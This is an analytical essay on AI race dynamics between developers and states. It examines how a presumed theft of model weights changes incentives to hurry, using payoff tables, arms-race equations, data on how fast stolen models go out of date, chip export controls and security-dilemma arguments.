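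Both can go into one calculation. Let *g* be the amount by which hurrying raises the developer's chance of finishing first, and *c* the cost of hurrying, mainly the added danger of an accident. Hurrying is worthwhile if

*g*(1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*) > *c*

A past theft raises *g*. A developer with a 12-month lead will probably win at any reasonable pace, so hurrying might add only 2 percentage points to its chances. With a 2-month lead, hurrying might add 30. The prospect of future thefts raises *q*. In this example, *W* − *L* stays at 100 and the downside of hurrying is 10. All these numbers are illustrative.

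| What the developer presumes | Lead | *g* | *q* | Gain from hurrying | Best choice if hurrying costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No theft, past or future | 12 months | 0.02 | 0 | 2 | Hold back |
| A rival has the last model but won't get the next | 2 months | 0.30 | 0 | 30 | Hurry |
| A rival has the last model and will probably get the next | 2 months | 0.30 | 0.8 | 6 | Hold back |
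| A rival doesn't have the last model but will probably get the next | 12 months | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Hold back |

The developer speeds up in only one of the four cases, when its old model has been stolen but it trusts its new security. With a 2-month lead, it should speed up unless it thinks the chance of future copying is above two-thirds.

Much of the disagreement on LessWrong is about how soon developers will have good security. In the exchange with tlevin, habryka expects developers to have no real protection against states for the foreseeable future, as with almost everything built with modern computers. On that view, *q* is high for every future model. The commenter who told the story of the theft and the secured company objects that the question is when extreme security arrives and whether a rival steals something important before then, rather than a choice between security and no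 security. Someone could accept both arguments about incentives and still side with either commenter, depending on how soon they expect good security.

The calculation also implies that improving security after a theft can lead a developer to hurry, because the next model is more worth racing for when it is less likely to be stolen. Suppose a developer presumes that a rival has its last model, and there is a 0.8 chance that the next will be stolen too. The gain from hurrying is 6, so it holds back. It then spends a year on its defences and reduces the chance to 0.2. The gain is now 24, so it hurries. The same defences would not have had this effect before the theft, because with its 12-month lead intact, the developer would have gained at most 2 by hurrying.

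Whether a developer speeds up depends on how much it trusts its new defences, almost regardless of how well they work. A limit on outgoing data, like the one in *AI 2027*, may be weaker than it looks, because developers could move to smaller models, or a thief might steal a compressed version that keeps most of the abilities. A developer that wrongly trusts its defences will speed up as much as one whose defences work, and its rival will also have the model.

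There is little public evidence about which presumption developers hold. Leading companies are spending heavily on security, and they would have less reason to do so if they expected a top state to copy everything regardless, though they also want to keep criminals out. This suggests that they expect *q* to fall, which would put a company that presumes a past theft close to the one dangerous row of the table. Their governments may be even closer to that row. After it lost its atomic monopoly, the United States went ahead with the hydrogen bomb on the assumption that being first with the new weapon would matter.

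A developer can also wait until it can protect its next model before building it. Anthropic gave better security as one of its reasons for delaying a training run in late 2026. The commenter on LessWrong doubts that many developers would pause to improve security when time is short, and thinks it would be better to pause once transformative AI exists than before.

### Where does the rival stand?

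A developer that presumes a theft usually doesn't know how large its lead is, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Its rival might be as far behind as before, might have caught up, or might already be building on the stolen model with its own methods.

In the exchange with tlevin, habryka treats this uncertainty about who is ahead as a more important cause of racing than the size of the prize. Two equally matched developers might each see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If being far behind would be a disaster, each will invest more to guard against it, then see the other investing more and increase its own investment again. They could stop if they could inspect each other's models. habryka therefore suspects that the best outcome is for the major powers to have access to each other's systems, through spies if necessary. He compares this to knowing how many nuclear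 weapons an opponent has.

tlevin replied that inspecting an opponent's warheads doesn't give you any warheads, whereas someone who gets to see a model's weights has the model. Extra warheads also do little to help a country make more of them, and beyond a few thousand they add almost nothing to its security. A model that can do AI research helps its holder build a better one. So a state that obtained such a model and left it idle might reasonably fear that its opponent wouldn't.

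Presumed theft seems to fit habryka's account of the danger better than his remedy. A theft informs only the thief. The owner learns nothing about its rival and has a new reason to doubt whatever it used to believe. If both sides presume theft, each thinks the other has seen its best work, though neither may have seen anything. The calming effect would appear only if both had actually stolen from each other, and recently enough for the copies to be a good guide to what the other side has now.

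Formal work also suggests that poor information can keep a race going. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes an economic model in which two firms compete to develop a technology, and each advance raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms can monitor each other precisely enough, they always stop eventually, though each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. The model assumes that the firms are rational and know exactly how dangerous each level of technology is, and real developers lack that knowledge. A developer that can no longer infer its rival's level from its rival's products is further from the conditions under which the model's firms always stop.

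A theft can also undermine a slowdown that both sides want. Under the US–Chinese agreement sketched in *ai 2040 transparency plan*, leaked weights would greatly accelerate covert projects, though not necessarily with fatal results. A developer that has agreed to slow down and later presumes its weights have leaked has to worry about rivals it can't identify.

### Theft in a payoff table

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, and theft is part of its argument. It tries to refute the view that two states face a prisoner's dilemma because AGI would give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to take control of everyone else. The paper starts with that dilemma, then changes two of the payoffs.

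| What a state does, and what its rival does | On the view that favours racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that a lead would last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races, rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back, rival holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races, rival races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back, rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that because companies can't yet keep their weights from a capable state, a competitor may catch up with a state that races ahead by stealing its weights, provided the competitor knows how to use and improve them. The competitor might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and a small lead might not bring dominance. For these reasons, they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, which makes it no better than mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

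That is true of the published payoffs only in a strict sense. A state does equally well either way if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, but this problem follows from the order alone.

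Two changes would repair the argument. The first is to count the further benefits that the paper says cooperation brings, such as joint safety research. If these raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, the states are in an assurance game, and a state should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below one half. The second is to include the effect of theft on losing, since the table includes only its effect on winning. If a state that holds back can steal the racer's model, losing is less bad, and its payoff should be higher than the 0 in the bottom row. If that payoff rose above 1, holding back would be the better reply even to a rival that raced.

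The theft in this table has not happened yet, so the prospect of it is a reason to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not ask what a state should do once it believes that its rival already has its current model. They argue about what would serve a state's interests, using payoffs they chose, and do not try to predict what companies will do. A laboratory whose managers estimate those payoffs differently could weigh the same considerations and decide to race.

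### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about actual behaviour. The researchers paired people recruited online, and each player acted as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last.

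The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Only winners then risked a setback, in which they would lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to how often a winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen it.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time, with a share of 64% in the lowest-risk group and 56% in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that players would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would matter, but the results supported neither prediction.

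The clearest other pattern was that players were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, the opponent's Unsafe choice raised that chance to an estimated value of about 65%.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result was statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113), and the two differ only in whether they account for the player's choice in the opening round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again.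 Simpler versions that don't separate these situations show no significant effect of position. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the effect of their position is also hard to separate from the habits that produced it.

The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that players copy each other's haste than to the idea that they hurry because their lead is shrinking. Copying still matters to the loop, because a rival that sees a developer hurry may do the same without knowing the reason. But Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are associations and don't isolate the effect of one player's move on the next.

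The players were also in a very different position from a laboratory that presumes a theft. Nobody in the experiment could steal anything. Players fell behind only through their own and their opponent's choices, and the screen showed exactly how far each had got. A developer that presumes theft may still be ahead, and has to guess whether its rival has caught up. A reckless player endangered only their own winnings, while an accident with advanced AI could harm rivals and everyone else. The players were competing for a few pounds over about twenty minutes, without a board, a regulator or colleagues who might resign.

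To test the first link directly, an experimenter would have to tell the leading player that the opponent may have copied their position, without revealing whether this was true. The experimenter could also tell half of the leaders that the opponent will be able to copy any future progress. If the distinction between past and future theft matters as much as the calculation suggests, those leaders should choose Unsafe less often than the rest.

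## How faster development makes spying more valuable and deepens suspicion

If a developer responds to a presumed theft by building faster, its rivals soon have a better model to steal, but anything they steal will also be out of date sooner. Which effect matters more depends mostly on how far behind the thief is and whether the stolen model can help build other models.

### How a stolen model ages

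METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. If a thief copies the best model of the day, then after 3.6 months the copy's time horizon is half that of the best model at that point, and after 7.2 months it is a quarter. After *t* months, it is 2^(−*t*/3.6) times that of the best model.

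The copy hasn't got any worse, though. Its value to the thief depends on whether it beats the thief's own models, which are improving too. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 27 hours, the highest that METR reported for public models in November 2026, and the thief's own models are 7.2 months behind and improve at the same rate.

| Months since the theft | Owner's best model | Stolen copy | Thief's own best model |
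| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 7 hours |
| 3.6 | 54 hours | 27 hours | 14 hours |
| 7.2 | 108 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |

At first, the stolen copy has four times the horizon of anything the thief could build. After 7.2 months, the thief can build a model that matches it, and the copy is no longer useful. In general, if the thief is *L* months behind and horizons double every *D* months, the copy starts with 2^(*L*/*D*) times the horizon of anything the thief could build and keeps some advantage for *L* months.

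If the doubling time falls from 7.2 months to 3.6 and the thief stays 7.2 months behind, the initial advantage from stealing a model rises from twofold to fourfold and lasts just as long. Faster development raises the value of theft less if the gap in months shrinks as everyone speeds up, or if the thief starts close behind. At the faster pace, a thief that trails by four months, roughly the gap for the best open Chinese models, gets a twofold advantage for four months. If it needs two months to get the copy running, it loses half of that time.

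The ratios between these time horizons are more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 10% error in the doubling time, a copy 7.2 months old would handle tasks between 21% and 28% as long as those the current model can handle.

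But a model that can only complete tasks a quarter as long doesn't necessarily have a quarter of the ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily each time the length is multiplied by the same factor. Difficulty therefore increases much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases in length.

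There is also a dispute about whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right, a stolen model becomes outdated more slowly in practice than METR's trend implies, but it also gives the thief a smaller initial advantage.

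### What outlasts the copy

If a stolen copy speeds up the thief's own research, the thief keeps that progress after the copy is obsolete. Suppose the copy lets the thief make 7.2 months of ordinary progress in 3.6 months. The thief's own models then reach a horizon of 27 hours when the owner's are at 54. The gap has halved to 3.6 months and stays halved even if the thief never uses the copy again.

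A doubling of research speed is plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. A thief would probably gain less because it would have fewer chips to run copies of the stolen model and the experiments they propose.

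The weights by themselves reveal little about how to build the next model. But Banerjee says that if a company has trained a model on its internal documents, a thief might be able to get trade secrets out of it simply by asking. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that this would work on current models. Still, a company that wants AI to do its research has good reason to train it on such documents, so the most useful internal models may also be the easiest to extract secrets from.

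### Why a thief would want to stay

An intelligence service needs a new copy every 3.6 months to stay at or above half the current horizon. Each break-in risks discovery, so it may be safer to keep one way in, such as a back door or a recruited employee, and copy each new model as the developer finishes it. The SolarWinds hackers had undetected access for 14 months, which would cover almost four doublings at the present rate. Faster development therefore favours lasting access over a single theft, and favours recruiting people who will still be in their jobs next year.

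Banerjee raises the possibility that a thief gets only one chance, because a developer that discovers a theft will tighten its security, though he suspects there may be many. A thief that expects only one chance has to decide when to use it. Stealing a model that will be ordinary in a few months would waste that chance if a model that greatly speeds up research is on the way. But waiting is risky too, since the developer may shut the thief out before that model exists.

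Lasting access also affects the first link. A developer that presumes a spy is still inside should expect to have its next model stolen too, which by the earlier calculation is a reason to hold back. It has most reason to hurry when it believes it has removed the spy. If the rival believes it can get back in, both links hold at once, although either the developer or the rival must be wrong.

### What chip controls do to the value of a copy

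A state has less reason to steal what it can buy or build. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and data centres that work together as one system count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get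 a licence.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, said the rule aimed to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing limits on shipping chips. The rule also formally abolished an export category for model weights, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. Abolishing the category makes little difference to spying, because spies take weights without seeking an export licence.

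The rule might slow releases by the Chinese company Moonshot. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. At METR's rate, the best models' time horizon grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in twelve. A company on the slower schedule would fall much further behind between releases, and a stolen model would close a larger gap.

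Closed models add to the pressure. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed a planned November release partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and American rivals. When developers can't train on rented chips or learn from a rival model's answers, stealing the weights is one of the few shortcuts left. This is presumably why Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as distillation gets harder.

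But a shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with a copy, because using it for large-scale research takes whole data centres. Controls on chips therefore make a copy more valuable as a substitute for training but less valuable as a research tool. This is a strong argument for the controls, since research is what would close the gap permanently.

Supporters of the controls have two further arguments. A longer lead gives the leading developers more time for caution, if they choose to use it. And a state's spies probably wanted the weights already, so if they are limited by skill and opportunity, a stronger motive won't lead to many more thefts. The second argument seems persuasive for an intelligence service that already treats AI laboratories as a top target, but less persuasive about what happens after a theft. A government that holds stolen weights might keep them secret while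 its companies are doing well and share them once those companies fall behind.

Companies can respond to denial in other ways. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Z.AI released a smaller model instead of the delayed one, with a new design that it says matches models three or four times the size. Evading the restrictions or inventing better designs may be easier than breaking into a well-guarded laboratory. The rule is only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet about its effect on espionage. The forecast about Moonshot comes from unnamed sources.

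### Secrecy, and an intruder whose purpose nobody knows

The steps a developer takes against spies also make it harder for others to see what it intends. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published its main conclusions and disclosed that the redactions mattered. A rival can therefore learn that Anthropic is speeding up, but not much about how. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence even when they could see it, and a rival has to guess at what was redacted or spy to find out.

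Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argues that two states that mean each other no harm, but don't trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. A serious cyberattack takes long preparation inside the target's network, so a state that might want to launch one later has to break in now. Early in Barack Obama's presidency, American hackers penetrated Iran's air defences, transport and financial systems in case talks over its nuclear programme failed.
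2. Defence also benefits from breaking in. A state that watches a rival's hackers at work can learn what they plan to attack and prepare for it.
3. The victim of an intrusion can't tell which purpose it serves, because the same access would do for both. It assumes the worst, and has a further reason to break into the intruder's systems.

Kello points out that in older security dilemmas, each side could usually learn what forces the other had, even if it doubted the other's intentions. In cyberspace, states often know too little about each other's capabilities or intentions.

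Buchanan thinks that states are in most danger when they have some information about each other's capabilities but large doubts remain, particularly if capabilities change faster than the information arrives. AI fits this argument well in some respects. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show how good the model inside it is. At METR's rate, a year-old report about a rival's best model would understate the current model's horizon by a factor of ten. Spies therefore have another reason to stay in place, because information about models goes out of date as quickly as the models do.

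The purpose of an intrusion is also unclear, since a spy with enough access to check on a rival's model may be able to copy it or tamper with its training so that it fails later. When a developer assumes its model has been stolen, its government also has a defensive reason to spy, because the most direct way to find out whether a rival has the weights is to search the rival's computers. If an innocent rival discovers the search, it will probably conclude that the intruder came to steal or sabotage, not to look for stolen weights, and its suspicion will then be based on a real intrusion.

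Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) raise several objections to the book in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6*. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies, argues that states mostly break into networks for broader reasons than protecting their own, such as economic gain in the case of Chinese industrial espionage. This objection is serious for AI because laboratories hold something well worth stealing, so a developer that finds an intruder and suspects theft may be right. Slayton also doubts that attackers generally have the advantage, and notes that officials who claim they do are often asking for more money and authority. Buchanan replies that he doesn't believe in a general advantage either, but that policymakers do, and their beliefs are what drive a security dilemma.

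Buchanan also describes how senior officials misread a 1998 break-in to American military networks. They feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack, but the culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun. Another contributor, Nina Kollars, thinks a state that isn't sure whether a rival government ordered an intrusion might instead decide not to retaliate. A laboratory that finds a Chinese hacker in its systems would face the same doubt, since some hackers have worked for the Chinese army by day and for themselves in the evening.

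### When spying reassures

Jon Lindsay, also writing in the roundtable, argues that spying may moderate a rivalry. American and Soviet spies taught each side what the other cared about and where it would resist, and he thinks this helped both avoid more damaging contests. He also cites war games in which American officials and officers were reluctant to use cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. Buchanan agreed that, as of 2018, no state had responded to a cyberattack with a military strike, but he feared that one might do so during an existing crisis.

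Spying could reassure an AI developer that its rival is not far ahead. Take again the two matched developers who each see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead, and suppose that one side's government places a spy who would notice such a lead 80% of the time. If the spy sees no sign of one, that side's estimate falls from 30% to about 8%, which removes much of its reason to hurry.

This kind of reassurance is possible only if the rival really isn't ahead, and at the present pace it would be out of date within months. It also works better for judging who is leading than for judging whether a theft has taken place. A lead is likely to leave traces all over a laboratory, but a stolen file could be on a few disks in an intelligence service's building, so a spy who fails to find it has learned little. If the target catches the spy, it has more reason for alarm than before.

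Constant intrusion does not always cause alarm, however. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes meetings with Taiwanese officials, chipmakers and researchers in July 2026. Almost everyone mentioned the 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day that Taiwan recorded on its government networks in 2024, but nobody seemed very worried. Lee considers this complacent, but it supports Lindsay's view that states can get used to espionage. A developer might not stay so calm after finding one successful intruder close to its most valuable model.

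### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that failed spying may be just as dangerous as successful spying. It considers an American project to build superintelligence before China does. If China can spy on the project, it may keep pace by stealing the research and the weights, and the United States will have paid for its rival's progress. If China can't, it may see that it is about to lose and attack the data centres or chip factories while there is still time.

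Katzke and Futerman take their premises from people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. These advocates assume that the first state to build it would gain a military advantage so decisive that even a nuclear-armed rival could not threaten retaliation, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these premises, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

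They consider three ways out and think none would work. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but electricity use, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably reveal it. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough that it shouldn't risk a war, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

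The claim about successful spying seems too strong. A thief with far fewer chips gets less out of a copy, and the copy soon goes out of date unless the thief keeps access. Theft would probably narrow the American lead without eliminating it. Katzke and Futerman allow for this when they write that theft could cancel "some of the lead".

The claim about force depends on more conditions. A state considering an attack has to weigh the losses from a war against how much the attack would reduce its rival's chance of dominance. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States became dominant and 40 in a war. If China thought that the United States had a 90% chance of dominance and that an attack would cut this to 30%, attacking would reduce its expected loss from American dominance by 60, which is more than it would lose in the war. If successful spying had already reduced the American chance to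 50%, an attack that cut it to 30% would reduce that expected loss by only 20, and China would be better off not attacking. To this extent, the argument that a rival has less reason to fight when it can steal is sound.

But good security also makes an attack harder to plan. A state that cannot see inside the project doesn't know which buildings matter, how close the project is to success, or whether a copy of the weights is stored elsewhere. If the attack would cut the American chance only from 90% to 70%, it is again not worth carrying out. Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by arguing that extreme security tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy in one attack. That is a reason to spread the work over several sites, although each additional site must also be guarded against spies.

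The past four years are mild evidence against the claim about force. The United States has openly tried to deny China the chips for advanced AI, and China has not gone to war over it. Its companies have instead turned to overseas data centres, distillation and better methods. However, probably few people in either government believed that the next model would decide who dominated the world, and the argument applies only once they do. A rival could also respond in ways other than keeping pace or going to war, such as quietly sabotaging the project or offering to negotiate.

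Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a gradual advance would probably not give anyone a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up or intervene early, so their argument depends on a sudden one. But a rival can attack in time only if it sees the advance coming, and the outward signs they list, such as electricity use and construction, show a project's size, not how close it is to a breakthrough. A rival with no spies inside the project might attack years too early, or wait for a clearer sign and miss its chance.

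## When the belief in theft and racing fulfils itself

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) introduced the idea with a story about a sound bank that is rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because believers then cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start. He also gave the example of an arms race, in which officials in two nations are convinced that war is inevitable. Each nation answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause one.

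A self-fulfilling belief can be hard to tell from one that was correct all along. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking what would have happened if the believer had thought otherwise. Suppose police attack a crowd because they take it for a violent mob, and the crowd fights back. The belief fulfilled itself only if the crowd would have gone home peacefully had the police shown restraint. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what has happened. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, and the expectation comes true, but Biggs doesn't count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because every driver understands why it happens.

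A race between AI developers could resemble the drivers' case more than the bank's. Two developers might each know that the other is racing only because it expects its rival to race, and still be unable to stop alone. If so, explaining the loop to them wouldn't be enough to end the race.

Biggs also reports evidence that should make us cautious about the bank story. Studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed had been in worse condition beforehand than those that survived. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that they often ruined sound banks. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money in the sound ones. A government with good intelligence might similarly reassure a nervous developer, but it would need to know that no theft had taken place,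 which is very hard to establish.

### What can a false belief make true?

A developer may believe that its rival has stolen its model, is racing, or is hostile. People easily move from one of these beliefs to another, but acting on each has different effects.

A developer's belief that a rival will steal its next model can come true because the developer's haste gives the rival more reason to spy. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has a 20% chance of trying to steal the model and half of all attempts succeed, so the chance of theft is 10%. If the developer's haste doubles the chance of an attempt, the chance of theft rises to 20%. A false belief about a past theft can't come true this way, because nothing the developer does now can change whether someone has already copied its weights.

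Merton also mentions the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true. If the developer in this example also improves its security until only one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance of a theft falls to 4%, even though the rival is twice as likely to try. Presuming theft therefore makes a future theft more likely only if the developer puts its effort into speed instead of defence, or if its defences don't work.

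A later theft can also seem to confirm an earlier one that never happened. Suppose a developer wrongly assumes in January that a rival has stolen its model, hurries, and then has its new model stolen in June. When investigators find a copy on the rival's servers in July, almost everyone will conclude that the developer was right in January, and the rival will struggle to persuade anyone that it was innocent then.

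The belief that a rival is racing can fulfil itself much more easily than the belief in theft. If the rival would rather hold back but speeds up when it sees others do so, a developer that races because of the belief can make it true within months. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the rival would have raced whatever the developer did, so the belief was already correct.

The belief that a rival is hostile fulfils itself more clearly in the rival's conduct than in its aims. Biggs lists "reactive conflict", in which one side attacks another that it thinks is aggressive and the other fights back, as a standard kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. A developer that treats its rival as an enemy, for example by lobbying for sanctions or asking its government to sabotage the rival's training runs, can expect hostile conduct in return. But the rival may still want only its own safety, and spy and race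 to get it.

False beliefs of this kind can last because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Biggs points out that police may lose little by attacking a peaceful crowd and a great deal by failing to control a violent one, so they act on weak evidence. Likewise, a developer that wrongly expects a race gives up some caution, while one that wrongly expects restraint may lose its lead for good. But this comparison leaves out the danger that a race creates for everyone, including the developer.

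Formal models of races can include that danger, and they can be used to work out how much suspicion it takes to start a race. None of the models discussed below includes theft, so any conclusion about theft drawn from them is an inference that depends on a guess about which inputs a presumed theft would change.

### An arms race in one equation

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed the best-known mathematical model of an arms race after the First World War. If the two sides have the same constants, each side's effort changes at the rate

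*k* × (rival's effort) − *a* × (own effort) + *g*

In *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, *k* stands for fear of the other side and *a* for "internal brakes" such as the economic burden. The last term, *g*, is a standing grievance that would keep a side arming even if its rival had no weapons.

When both sides make the same effort, it settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*), as long as *k* is smaller than *a*. With *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.1, effort settles at 0.5 if *k* is 0.3, and at 2.0 if *k* is 0.45. Once *k* reaches 0.5, effort grows without limit, because fear is at least as strong as restraint. The table shows what happens when each side starts with an effort of 0.5.

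| *k* | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 20 periods | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.21 | 4.80 | No limit |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured *k* for AI developers. But they show that a modest increase in fear can have a large effect when the restraints on a race are barely strong enough to contain it. After one period, it would also be hard to tell a race that will eventually settle from one that won't.

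Presumed theft could raise *k*. Suppose each developer reacts to its estimate of its rival's effort, which is 50% too high because it assumes the rival is building on stolen weights. This has the same effect as raising *k* by 50%, from 0.3 to 0.45. At the start each side's effort is 0.5, but the other believes it is 0.75. Within four periods both efforts have passed 0.75, so the original belief has come true, and they keep rising towards 2.0. Both sides have also raised their estimates, so each still overestimates the other's effort by 50%.

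In this example, one frightened developer is not enough to start an endless race. The two developers' efforts would grow without limit if both had a *k* of 0.6, but they settle at about 1.6 and 1.1 if one developer stays at 0.3. That is mildly reassuring, since Chinese developers have less reason than American ones to presume that a rival has their models. But the calmer developer still more than doubles its effort, from 0.5 to 1.1, even though it is no more fearful than before.

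A presumed theft might change the other constants instead. If it only doubles the grievance, *g*, effort also doubles but still settles. If a developer expects to lose its next model too, it has less to gain by hurrying, which would lower *k*.

The equation's main weakness is that each side responds by a fixed rule rather than making decisions, so it cannot see where the race is going or offer to stop. Smith adds in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson didn't specify what the model referred to. This made it useful for thinking about many kinds of rivalry, but it also means nobody can test it without first adding an interpretation. For AI, "effort" could mean spending, chips or the share of staff moved off safety work, and developers could race in one of these without racing in the others.

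### How sure must each side be?

In an assurance game, each side does best if both hold back. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to each developer, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and holding back alone 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The developer should therefore hold back if *p* is at least one half.

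A past theft makes it worse to be the only developer holding back, while an expected theft makes it less rewarding to be the only one racing. The two therefore push this requirement in opposite directions, as they do the choice of speed.

| What the developer presumes | Value of holding back alone | Value of racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No theft | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
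| The rival has the current model | −1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The rival will copy the next model | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both | −1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The two effects cancel exactly in the last row only because of the numbers chosen.

Suppose two developers each see a 60% chance that the other will hold back. If neither considers theft, both hold back. If each presumes that the other has a copy of its current model, each must be at least 67% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same, so both race, although neither has become more pessimistic about the other's plans. When each sees the other racing, its 60% estimate falls sharply, because it now has good evidence that its rival wanted a race, even though neither did.

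A developer may have reason to race without presuming a theft. Suppose it is confident that nobody has its weights, but sees a 55% chance that its rival presumes a theft and will race because of it. The chance that the rival holds back is then at most 45%, so the developer should race. The rival may have presumed no theft and been about to hold back. But if it has the same worry about the developer, both can end up racing even though neither has had its weights stolen or believes it has.

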